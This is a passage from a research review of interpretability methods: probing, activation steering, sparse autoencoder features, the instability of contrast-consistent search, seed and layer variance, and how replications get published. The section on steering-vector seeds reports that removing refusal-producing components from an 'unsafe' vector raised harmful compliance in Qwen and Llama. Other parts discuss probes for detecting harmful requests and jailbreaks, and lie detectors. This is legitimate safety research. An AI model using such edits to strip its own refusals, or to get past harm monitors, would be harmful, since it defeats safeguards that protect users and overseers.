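|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.741 | – |
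| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Bag of words | – | 0.914 |

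The gaps in steering are larger than they look. A reply with no zero ratings scores at least 1, so with an average of 0.239, at most 24% of the replies steered by difference in means included the concept, followed the request and were fluent, even minimally. For prompting, the share was between 45% and 89%. Prompting's lead also grew with model size. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, was close to prompting on the first of the 2B model's layers but far behind on the 9B model.

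How well a method detected a concept was almost unrelated to how well it steered towards that concept. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. Using labelled examples to pick a better SAE feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

The bag-of-words baseline, which uses only the text and not the model, scored 0.914 on detection, 0.028 below the best method. Wu and colleagues attribute its high score to statistical biases in text written by a language model. Activations still have an advantage when concepts are rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples, so that only about 1% of passages contained the concept, and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Depending on the layer, difference in means scored between 0.71 and 0.79, and the bag of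 words between 0.52 and 0.56. On balanced data, the two differed by at most 0.04.

AxBench has its own weaknesses. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels for SAE features often describe particular words and miss broader ideas, so the SAE scores partly reflect bad labels. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that many of the concepts are very specific, and that the requests are sampled at random and not designed to test those concepts. Mentioning a bridge while answering an unrelated question is a rather artificial task, but a prompt can at least explain to the model what is wanted.

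### Other comparisons with prompting

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024), an earlier comparison, reached similar conclusions about prompting but ranked the other methods differently. The researchers tried to make four models mention ten simple topics, such as yoga, coffee and San Francisco, while completing open-ended prompts. To compare methods fairly, they measured each edit as a share of the activation's length. For example, (3, 4) has length 5, so turning it into (3, 5) is an edit of 1/5, or 20%.

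The best interpretability method was the logit lens, which reads off the words the model would predict if an activation came from the last layer. Bhalla and colleagues steered with it by raising the target word's score and converting the result back into an activation. The logit lens and a trained variant succeeded about 50% to 60% of the time with little loss of coherence. SAE features, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits, even though the probes had classified their test sentences with 100% accuracy. Prompting beat all these methods on the models that could follow instructions.

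How well the logit lens works depends on the task. Bhalla and colleagues counted an attempt as successful when the target word appeared, and the logit lens directly makes that word more likely. They could not use it for one of their three harder targets, making the model write in French, because no single set of words represents the language. Prompting generally did best on those three targets too.

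Later work has improved SAE results on AxBench. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that most SAE features either respond to a concept in the input or affect the output, but few do both. Choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the steering score. In Gemma-2-9B, SAE features then beat the other activation methods at layer 31 and reached 90.7% of the best one's score at layer 20. Much of the original gap therefore came from choosing the wrong features.

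Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with tags that users had given to Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They matched features in Gemma-2-9B with these tags and kept only the best matches. Steering with these features scored close to the published result for LoRA but below prompting. The comparison with LoRA favors SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original benchmark and did not rerun it on their own concepts. Those concepts were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on the original benchmark.

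*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains an edit to a model's activations that reproduces the effect of a prompt. This method achieved the best published scores on AxBench at layer 20 of both Gemma models, ahead of prompting. Its answers included the concept more reliably, which accounts for the gain, but in the smaller model they were also noticeably less relevant. The original finding that prompting beats every activation method therefore no longer holds on those two parts of the benchmark.

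### SAE features as probes

If SAE features correspond to the concepts a model uses, a probe that relies on a few of them should need less data and be less likely to pick up confounders. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary kinds of probe and recorded its test score. Then they added SAE probes to the choices and repeated the process.

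Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average score. They were chosen on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but they did not do better on the test data. They also did not improve the average when training examples were few or one class was rare. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, they did no better when training labels were wrong and often did worse when the test data was altered. One feature that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French.

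These results conflicted with a 2024 report by Anthropic researchers that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest this was because the Anthropic result came from a single dataset and the ordinary probe used as its baseline was weak. The SAE probe used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, and the ordinary probe used the highest value of each number in the activation. Taking the highest value makes sense for features but not for activations, where a single number rarely has a meaning of its own.

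| Comparison | Datasets on which SAE probes win |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of probe see only the last token | 2.2% |
| SAE probe sees the whole text, ordinary probe only the last token | 19.6% |
| Both can use the whole text, with a better ordinary probe | 8.7% |

The better baseline learned which tokens to attend to. More than half of the SAEs' advantage in the middle row, where they help on a fifth of tasks, came from giving the SAE probes more text than the baseline. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls the new results "substantially more negative" than those in the same researchers' earlier post.

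Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result on a task closer to real monitoring. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests and tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, while a probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones, and training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Partly because of this result, DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority.

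Sam Marks, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, replied that even a perfect SAE might fail this test. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, a hypothesis that may be false however good the features are. This explanation is incomplete, because the SAE also lost some of the relevant information. Smith and colleagues trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, with no limit on the number of features, and these probes also did significantly worse on new data.

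SAEs did help find faults in the data. Smith and colleagues used them to discover formatting differences between harmful and harmless prompts, then removed these differences before training any of the probes. Removing them may have made the ordinary probes look better. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that logistic regression could expose similar faults, such as a tendency for human-written texts to end in a space and AI-written ones in a full stop.

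### Is prompting a fair baseline?

Jørgensen and Hansen say that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train models to follow prompts. They describe steering as controlled damage that is less useful in products but valuable in research, where it can show whether a feature's label is right. Whether this defence works depends on what the steering is for.

Users don't care why prompting works better, so explaining the difference doesn't support the claim that steering is a good way to control what a model writes. A method that needs access to the model's activations should also offer some advantage in return. Steering can still be useful alongside prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* found that models followed instructions more accurately with both than with a prompt alone, though the output of some models became somewhat less coherent. Braun and colleagues had earlier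 found a similar benefit for summaries.

The defence is much stronger when the purpose is to learn what a direction does. A prompt about coffee can make a model write about coffee, but that reveals nothing about the feature labelled "coffee", so the relevant baselines are random vectors and other features. Jørgensen and Hansen's relabelled features nearly matched prompting when judged only on how well the text included the concept, which is good evidence for the features' labels. Some experiments can't use a prompt at all. In the concept-injection studies, a prompt would have put the concept in the text, where the model could read it.

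Wu and colleagues mention that steering may have another advantage, because users can get around prompts with jailbreaks. AxBench can't show whether steering resists jailbreaks better, because all its requests are ordinary. A direct test would use a prompt and a steering vector for the same goal, have users try to override each, and compare how often they succeed.

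## How much do results vary with seed, layer and prompt, and what do papers report?

Beating a strong baseline means little if a second run would give a very different score. This variation depends on the method and the data. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) scored about 99% on statements about cities with each of 30 seeds, but its accuracy on one entailment dataset ranged from 49% to 90%. Difference in means has no seed, but its results change with the training examples, the layer and the prompt. Three of the best-known probing papers report little of this variation, so it is hard to tell how far a sound replication might differ from the original.

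### Six sources of variation

Some of the variation is random and comes from a probe's starting weights and the sample of examples used to train or test it. The rest comes from the researcher's choice of layer, token position, prompt wording and steering strength. Researchers can measure the random variation by repeating runs, but they have to try alternative settings to measure the effect of their choices.

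CCS and neural networks like the one Azaria and Mitchell trained start from random weights. Difference in means and PCA are direct calculations that always give the same direction for the same activations. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, which training reaches from any starting point if it runs long enough.

A method without a seed still depends on its training sample. Suppose the true difference between two classes is a vector of length 10 in 4,096 dimensions, and each coordinate varies independently within a class with a standard deviation of 1. With n examples per class, the error in the estimated difference has a typical length of

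√(2 × 4,096 / n)

For n = 100 this is 9.1, almost as long as the true vector. Two researchers who separately drew 100 examples per class would get vectors with a cosine similarity of only about 100/(100 + 82) = 0.55. With 1,000 examples per class, the similarity would be about 0.92. These numbers are only illustrative, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Researchers can check with little compute by recomputing the vector from a second sample.

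The researcher's choices of layer, token position, prompt and steering strength can matter just as much. Azaria and Mitchell's average accuracy on OPT-6.7B was 64% at the last layer and 71% at layer 20, and for negated statements, changing the layer can reverse a truth probe's ranking. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-70B, information about a city statement accumulates at the full stop, but they did not see this for statements about Spanish words. Burns and colleagues report that the standard deviation of accuracy across prompt wordings averaged 3.2 points for CCS and 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot answers. Steering strength can change the result abruptly. When steered with a coffee feature, Llama named coffee as its favourite drink at a strength of 5 and hot tea at 6.

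The effect of a misleading prompt can also depend on which part of the model is probed. Burns and colleagues found that misleading prompts did not reduce CCS's accuracy on activations from UnifiedQA's encoder. On decoder activations, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers. They chose the encoder because it generally gave a lower CCS loss, which can be measured without labels, but the robustness they reported still depends on that choice.

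### Thirty runs of contrast-consistent search

Schouten and Bloem measured the effect of starting weights directly. They trained CCS with 30 seeds on each of nine datasets, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7B and two token positions. The table gives the mean accuracy and the standard deviation across seeds, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Activation at the answer | Activation at the full stop |
|---|---|---|
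| Number comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 91 ± 0 |
| Spanish translations | 99 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 |
| Cities and countries | 99 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0 | 93 ± 0 |
| Film reviews | 87 ± 0 | 87 ± 7 |
| EntailmentBank (science statements) | 79 ± 10 | 82 ± 16 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 71 ± 14 | 85 ± 6 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 59 ± 6 | 48 ± 2 |
| RTE (entailment) | 54 ± 6 | 54 ± 7 |

For the first four datasets, one run tells a researcher nearly everything. For SNLI at the answer token, a single run typically misses the mean by about 14 points. If the standard deviation across seeds is s, the average of n runs has a standard error of s/√n, and the difference between two independent averages has a standard deviation of s√(2/n). With s = 14:

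| Seeds in each study | Standard error of the average | Standard deviation of the difference between two studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 19.8 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| 30 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

Two teams that each ran the same code once, with different seeds, could easily get scores 20 points apart, and someone who knew only the scores might call the second study a failed reproduction. If each team ran 30 seeds, a gap that large would be strong evidence of a real difference in data or method. More seeds don't reduce the error from the choice of test questions, which alone gives an accuracy of 71% on 400 questions a standard error of 2.3 points.

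An average can also hide the shape of the results. Schouten and Bloem also give the lowest, median and highest accuracy over 30 seeds. For EntailmentBank at the full stop, these are 48%, 93% and 94%. At least half of the runs therefore scored 93% or more, while at least one did no better than guessing, so a mean somewhere between would describe hardly any of them. (These figures and the means above can't come from the same runs scored in the same way. For EntailmentBank at the answer token, they give a lowest accuracy of 84%, which is above the mean of 79%.)

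Burns and colleagues kept the run with the lowest loss out of ten instead of averaging them. This is legitimate because the loss uses no labels, and it might avoid most of the bad runs. But a low loss doesn't guarantee that a probe has found truth. In the "Banana" experiments, probes that differed only in their seeds detected different features. Plotting loss against accuracy for Schouten and Bloem's 30 runs on each unstable dataset would show how well choosing by loss works.

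### A version without starting weights

Schouten and Bloem also derived a form of CCS that they can solve directly. PCA on contrast pairs rewards a direction both for large scores and for opposite ones, so it can pick a direction along which the activations vary a lot even if the two scores in a pair, s⁺ and s⁻, aren't opposites. The new method looks only for the direction in which the average product E[s⁺s⁻] is most negative. Here is a small example with four questions:

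| Right answer | h⁺ | h⁻ | Gap h⁺ − h⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (2, 6) | (−2, 0) | (4, 6) |
| yes | (2, −6) | (−2, 0) | (4, −6) |
| no | (−2, 6) | (2, 0) | (−4, 6) |
| no | (−2, −6) | (2, 0) | (−4, −6) |

The gaps have a variance of 16 in the first number and 36 in the second, so PCA picks the second and gets half the questions right. The average product is −4 in the first number and 0 in the second, so the new method picks the first and gets all four right. Likewise, in the real data, PCA scored 51% on city statements at the full stop, and the new method scored 99%.

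Finding this direction is an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation that needs no starting weights. It returns a set of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the paired scores oppose each other. The new method matched CCS's accuracy almost exactly where CCS was stable, and fell within CCS's range where it was unstable. On SNLI at the answer token, the new method scored 82%, while CCS ranged from 49% to 90% with a median of 86%. The method therefore makes the result repeatable but doesn't reliably find the best probe.

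The eigenvalues may explain why CCS is unstable on some datasets. For Amazon reviews, the first eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, so the pairs differed mainly in one way. For the datasets on which CCS was unreliable, several eigenvalues were similar in size, and different starting weights could lead to different features. On COPA, the first direction seemed to track whether an answer was pleasant, separating "His guests were gracious" from "His guests went hungry", for example. The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly above the best of the 30 CCS runs (68%). Schouten and Bloem identified the first direction by reading its most extreme examples and the second by checking it against labels, so both interpretations need testing on new data. If the interpretations are right, averaging over seeds on COPA would mix probes for different properties and hide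 why the probes disagree.

### Resampling the data

A study of circuit discovery shows how much the choice of examples can matter. A circuit is a small set of connections inside a model that is supposed to account for one behaviour, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. To find it, researchers replace the signal in a connection with the signal from an altered prompt and measure how the output changes. They average this effect over many prompts and keep the connections with the largest averages.

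Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested the stability of this circuit-search procedure on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They used the bootstrap to make 100 new datasets, each the same size as the original and drawn from it at random, with repeats. They searched for a circuit with each dataset and compared the circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 20 connections that share 14 have an index of 14/26, or 0.54.

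The average index was 0.56 under the bootstrap, 0.80 with paraphrased prompts, and 0.79 with new prompts of the same kind. This suggests that resampling matters more than wording, but the paraphrase average excludes the subject–verb task, so the averages don't cover the same tasks.

Part of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of connections in GPT-2 Small exactly, a connection's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. A popular approximation increased this relative variation, often to more than the average effect.

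The search settings also affected which circuit was found. On a task about comparing years, two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama, with only three connections in common (a Jaccard index of 0.086). The two circuits performed similarly, each disagreeing with the full model on about 20% of prompts. Similar performance doesn't show that two analyses have found the same thing, as with the many CCS directions that classify equally well.

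These numbers don't transfer directly to probes and steering vectors. Circuit discovery either keeps or drops each connection, so a small change in a score near the cutoff changes the circuit, whereas a small change in a class average only slightly changes a steering vector's direction. But the same kind of test is easy to apply to probes and steering vectors. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. For a steering vector, a researcher could resample the training pairs and report the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors, along with the spread in their effects on the model's output.

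### A second seed for steering vectors

Steering methods that train a network have a random seed. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) trained a small sparse autoencoder with 16 features to split a difference-in-means vector into narrower parts. One of their vectors contrasted unsafe replies with safe ones, but adding it rarely made models more willing to answer harmful requests. They found that some of this vector's parts produced refusals, and they removed one of those parts. They repeated the work with one other seed.

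The table shows how much each model complied with harmful requests on a benchmark called StrongREJECT, first without steering and then with the edited vector:

| Model and layer | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.018 → 0.352 | 0.028 → 0.373 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.022 → 0.046 | 0.031 → 0.037 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 0.015 → 0.084 | 0.016 → 0.106 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 0.015 → 0.008 | no refusal part found |

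The large effect in the first row and the moderate one in the third appeared with both seeds. The small rise in the second row was distinguishable from zero only with the first seed, where its 95% interval ran from 0.002 to 0.046. With the second seed, the interval ran from −0.011 to 0.025. The unsteered models' scores also changed, although they involve no vector. That part of the variation probably comes from the random choice of test prompts or the random sampling of replies, so the check doesn't isolate the effect of the autoencoder's starting weights.

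One comparison reversed when the seed changed. Hiramatsu and colleagues measured how consistently each vector introduced the same concept across different requests. In Qwen at layer 13, the whole unsafe vector scored 0.504 with the first seed and its parts averaged 0.438. With the second seed, the whole vector scored 0.505 and the parts averaged 0.574. They write that the parts "again" beat the whole vector in every case, but with the first seed the parts had done so in only seven of eight cases. The reversal shows that this result is fragile, though two seeds are too few to estimate how much it varies.

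### Choosing the best result on test data

Random variation also inflates scores when a researcher tries many options and reports the best. If a probe has learned nothing and its true accuracy is 50% at every layer, its measured accuracy on 50 test questions has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or 7.1 percentage points. If the scores at 32 layers were independent, the best would on average be about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, or about 65%.

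| Options tried | Expected best score, 50 questions | Expected best score, 400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 layers | 58% | 53% |
| 32 layers | 65% | 55% |
| 32 layers × 5 strengths | 69% | 57% |

Choosing the layer or steering strength that scores best on the test questions inflates the reported score. Neighbouring layers usually give similar scores, so the inflation is smaller than it would be if the scores were independent. It is also small when one option is clearly better than the rest, because chance then has little influence on which one is chosen. Researchers can avoid the inflation by choosing the layer or strength on validation data and reporting the score on questions they didn't use to choose it.

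Reporting only the best seed can also make chance-level accuracy look like a modest success. Over 30 seeds, Schouten and Bloem found a median accuracy of 50% on RTE at the answer token, but the best run reached 61%.

Selection on test data doesn't always change the result, however. Azaria and Mitchell's 71% accuracy for OPT is the best of five layer averages, all measured on the test topics. Their accuracy figures for each topic allow a fairer calculation, in which each topic is scored using the layer that does best on the other five. That layer is layer 20 all six times, so the result is still 71%. Raj's average steering effect likewise hardly shrank on new questions.

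### What the papers report

Three of the most influential probing papers handle these issues differently:

| | Burns and colleagues | Azaria and Mitchell | Marks and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Six, of several types | Two | Three, all LLaMA-2 |
| Seeds | Ten runs, lowest loss kept | Three runs, averaged | Not stated; difference in means needs none |
| Spread or interval | Standard deviation across prompts | None in the main table | None in the table of steering results |
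| Baselines | Zero-shot answers, PCA | Classifier on BERT activations, few-shot prompting, probability of "It is true that…" | Few-shot prompting, probe trained on likely and unlikely text |
| Choice of layer | Last layer; encoder or decoder by lower loss | Best of five on the test topics | Experiment that copies activations between prompts |
| Released | Code | Dataset | Code and data |

None of the three papers reports the spread across seeds with its main results. The figures in brackets in Burns and colleagues' main table show variation between prompts, though readers could easily mistake it for variation between seeds. A method can give similar results across prompts and still depend heavily on its starting weights.

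The strongest practice in the table is Marks and Tegmark's method for choosing a layer. They looked for activations that changed the model's answer when copied from one prompt to another, so they did not need to compare probe scores on the test sets. This avoids choosing a layer just because it scored well on those sets by chance, though the layer could still be a poor choice for other statements.

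Steering papers also differ in which data they use to choose where to intervene. Li and colleagues chose attention heads on validation data, while Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer on the same questions they used to report results. Arditi and colleagues tested their refusal direction on 13 models, which shows variation between models that repeated runs on one model can't show.

Researchers can use released code to resolve what a paper's description leaves unclear. Cooney and colleagues, for example, matched the detection rate that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published for their lie detector only when they set the threshold as the released code did, rather than as the paper described.

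## How does publication shape which results are accepted?

The main criticisms of contrast-consistent search (CCS) appeared as forum posts and preprints within about a year of the original preprint. A peer-reviewed journal published one of them in 2025. Fast, open posting therefore helped correct the original claim, but it left the corrections scattered, and at least one 2026 paper cites CCS without citing any of the criticisms. Several researchers also worry that the rapid growth in the number of papers lets weak results through, though none of them has shown that it does.

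### From preprint to journal

Burns and colleagues posted CCS as a preprint in December 2022 and later published a conference version. The critics mostly used faster routes:

| Work | Where it appeared | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Preprint, then conference paper | December 2022 (preprint) |
| Roger | Forum post | 2023 |
| Levinstein and Herrmann | Preprint, then philosophy journal | 2023, then July 2025 |
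| Farquhar and colleagues | Preprint | 2023 |
| Marks | Forum post | January 2024 |

Levinstein and Herrmann's article appeared in the July 2025 issue of *Philosophical Studies*, 31 months after the CCS preprint and at least a year and a half after their own preprint. Journals often publish articles online before the issue comes out, so the real delay may have been shorter. Still, anyone who waited for the journal would have learned about the problem with negated sentences long after forum readers did.

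Other claims about probes and steering had a similar wait for an outside test:

| Claim | Original | An independent retest |
|---|---|---|
| Truth classifier (Azaria and Mitchell) | 2023 | 2023 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 2023 | 2024 |
| Refusal direction | 2024 | 2025 |
| SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones | 2024 | 2025 |
| SAE features steer a model | 2024 | 2026 |
| Instruction-pair lie probe | 2025 | 2025 |

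The table includes only claims that somebody has retested, so it can't show how long it typically takes for a claim to be retested, or how many claims never are.

Preprints can also change after critics have read them. In later versions of the CCS paper, Burns and colleagues changed the accuracy of one baseline and corrected the description of a figure. Revisions like these improve the paper, but someone who reads only the latest version may not understand the early critics' objections.

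### "Exclusive or" in a comment thread

One of the quickest replications in this field began with doubts about a critique by Farquhar and colleagues, which had found that probes could sort film reviews by whether "Banana" or "Shed" followed the text. Sam Marks commented under a forum post about the paper that some of the results didn't seem possible. Rohin Shah, a co-author, replied that when a model represents two features along directions in its activations, it may well represent their "exclusive or" too, even if it has no obvious use for it.

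The exclusive or (XOR) of two yes-or-no features is true when exactly one of them is true. A linear probe can't compute it from the two features alone. If the features a and b are each 0 or 1, the probe's score is w₁a + w₂b + c. The score would have to be positive for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and negative for (0, 0) and (1, 1). But the first two scores add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the last two, so the first two can't both be positive while the last two are both negative. If a linear probe detects an XOR, the activations must contain something beyond the two separate features.

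In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) set out to prove Shah wrong. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of the city statements from *The Geometry of Truth* and "Bob:" in front of the rest, then trained linear probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. One probe had to detect whether the text either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. A model has no obvious use for this information. Yet for every XOR that Marks tried, some probe was perfect or nearly perfect. Marks wrote that "Rohin was right and I was wrong", though Shah had not claimed that the pattern would hold for all features.

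The result matters for every linear probe, not only for CCS. Suppose that a is truth and that some unrelated feature b is always 0 in the training data. Then a and the XOR of a and b are identical there, and a probe that relies equally on both has the score

a + (a XOR b)

If b is always 1 in the test data, the XOR becomes 1 − a, and the score is 1 for both true and false statements. A probe would then fail whenever an unrelated feature changed. Marks pointed out that probes usually don't fail this way. A truth probe trained on the "Alice" statements worked on the "Bob" statements, so the XOR direction is probably weaker than the truth direction. Transfer from plain to negated statements was worse. The polarity-sensitive direction that Bürger and colleagues described later that year fits this account, because it encodes the XOR of truth and negation.

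Readers then tested the claim in the comments under *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*. One tried it on an unnamed internal model, using Amazon reviews with "Alice" or "Bob" in front. Probes for the two separate features were more than 90% accurate, but accuracy on their XOR reached only 75%. A probe could do that well without any XOR direction, because "a or b" agrees with the XOR on three of the four combinations, if all four are equally common. The commenter had low confidence in the result and promised an update, and Marks offered to try the same data on LLaMA-2-13B, but neither reported an outcome in the thread.

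Another reader found a flaw in a control experiment. To check whether XORs appear by chance in any large network, Marks had shuffled LLaMA's weights and trained the probes again. Some scored below 50%, which shouldn't happen if the probes had learned nothing. This happened because of how Marks had split a small, balanced dataset into training and test statements. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false, and the training set gets all five true ones and three of the false ones. The two left for testing are false, so a probe that has learned to associate India with truth gets both wrong.

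Marks accepted the point, said that people split their data this way all the time, and reran the probes on 10,000 generated texts. The flaw lowers scores, so it can't explain the near-perfect scores on the real model. But it could have made the shuffled network look worse than it was, and so exaggerated the difference between the two.

A third exchange limited the claim. One commenter asked whether activations could linearly represent every XOR of many features, including XORs of three or more, and another proved that this would take at least 2^(n/2) dimensions for n independent features. For 25 features, that is about 5,793 dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120, so the model can't linearly represent every XOR of 25 independent features.

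By the end of the discussion, Marks and Shah agreed on the observation but not on its cause. Marks leaned towards thinking that a probe can piece together an XOR from many features that the model computes for other reasons. Shah thought that some XORs were useful to the model and the rest were by-products. Both thought that XOR directions are probably weak. Marks said there would be reason to feel better about CCS if these directions turned out not to matter in practice. Shah saw no good reason to expect unsupervised probes to work better than supervised ones, and would nearly always use labels.

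A challenge to a critique of CCS ended up supporting the critique. A journal would probably not have published most of these steps, because they were too small or too tentative. But the internal-model result also shows a weakness of comment threads, which is that nobody has to finish the work they start there.

### More papers than anyone can check

Most work on probing and steering first appears on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announced the server's new limit on submissions, reports that arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years and again over the next two. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

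From October 1, 2026, the server limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while the organisation improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI tools. Submissions still reached another record in October, at 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October has one day more than September, and the daily average rose by only about 1%. The monthly total had grown by nearly 3% a month on average over the previous two years, so the limit may have slowed the growth, but one month of data is too little to tell.

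The limit is also easy to get around. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can take turns submitting, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) noted. Avasthi (2026) objects that the policy ties the pace of science to how much time volunteer moderators have. Avasthi adds that submissions in the server's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years and that rejected papers count towards the limit. Counting rejected papers could discourage short replication notes, if authors think moderators are more likely to reject them.

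Two counts of conference papers show that safety and interpretability research has grown faster than AI research as a whole. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted topic keywords at five conferences.

| Accepted papers | 2023 | 2025 | Growth |
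|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, ten conferences | 160 | 1,282 | 8.0 times |
| All topics, same ten conferences | 10,736 | 20,160 | 1.9 times |
| "Mechanistic interpretability", five conferences | 13 | 100 | 7.7 times |
| All topics, same five conferences | 12,121 | 19,800 | 1.6 times |

Interpretability was the main topic of 761 of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva counted from 2020 to 2025, more than any other topic. The numbers depend on definitions, since Silva left out general work on robustness and on explaining narrow models, and Khanbayov and Kurban's keyword search misses probing papers that don't use the keyword. All of these papers had passed peer review, so the growth isn't confined to unreviewed preprints.

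Some researchers think this growth harms reliability. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, warns that without stronger research practices, the number of publications could grow until good results are too hard to pick out. In a talk abstract, Da Silva and colleagues argue that the rush towards new benchmarks and capabilities is one reason researchers have overlooked how robust interpretability methods are. Their experiments on up to 36 models are good evidence that steering methods are less robust than first reported. The experiments aren't evidence that the rush is to blame, because researchers in a less hurried field could also have tested these methods on too few models.

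None of these works shows that publishing more papers makes researchers accept weaker results. Growth also brings in more people to check old claims, and many of the retests of probes and steering vectors were done in 2025 and 2026, when the most papers were published. Researchers could test the effect directly by following a set of refuted claims over several years and measuring whether papers mention the refutations less often as the field grows.

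### Do later papers mention the critiques?

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, propose telling a model during training how reliable its feedback is. To explain why this might work, they argue that models often have knowledge they don't express. They cite CCS as evidence that directions in activation space "recover latent truth-related information", and Azaria and Mitchell for the claim that internal signals can show whether a statement is true when the text is misleading. They do not cite Roger's post, the paper by Farquhar and colleagues, or Levinstein and Herrmann, who criticised both methods.

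The omission does little harm here, because the wording is cautious and CCS does recover information related to truth on ordinary benchmarks. Harris and colleagues also don't use a CCS probe in their experiments, so their results would stand even if the method had failed completely. Still, a reader who knows CCS only from this paper would not learn that the same method can detect a random word or a character's opinion. The models trained to give wrong answers when "Bob" appears in the prompt would have supported the argument better.

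A single paper is almost no evidence of how common such omissions are, since a random pick could turn one up even if only 5% of the papers that cite CCS left out the critiques. Estimating the share to within about ten percentage points would require a random sample of roughly 100 papers, with someone reading each citation in context. The sample should separate papers that run CCS from papers that mention it as background. Canavan and colleagues, who ran it in 2026, tested a proposed remedy for the "Banana" problem, so they clearly knew about the criticism.

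Raw citation counts can't replace this kind of reading. A paper that cites CCS to criticise it adds as much to the total as one that relies on it. A forum post may also have changed many researchers' minds but have few formal citations. Papers can cite forum posts, though, and Harris and colleagues' reference list links to a report on the AI Alignment Forum.

### Where replications appear

Many replications of probing results appear in papers about something else. Casademunt and colleagues reproduced a lie probe to use it on Chinese models, Laurito and colleagues repeated the "Banana" experiments to test a fix, and Wen and colleagues ran CCS as a baseline for a new method. Researchers have more reason to tune a method carefully when they need it for their own work than when they want to outperform it. The titles of these papers may not mention the replication, so people who rely on the original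 result can easily miss it.

Researchers in usable security, who study how people deal with things like passwords and phishing emails, have tried to make replications easier to publish and find. Their main conference, SOUPS, asks authors to begin the titles of replication papers with "Replication:" and says that confirming an earlier finding counts as a contribution. It prefers replications of influential results that haven't already been replicated many times.

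*A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (Mack, Berens and colleagues, 2026) searched 13 conferences and workshops and found only 24 replication papers from 2016 to 2025, about one per venue every five years. Only about half of the venues explicitly invite replications. Almost half of the 24 papers appeared at SOUPS, which suggests that clear rules help, although researchers who care about replication may also choose to submit there.

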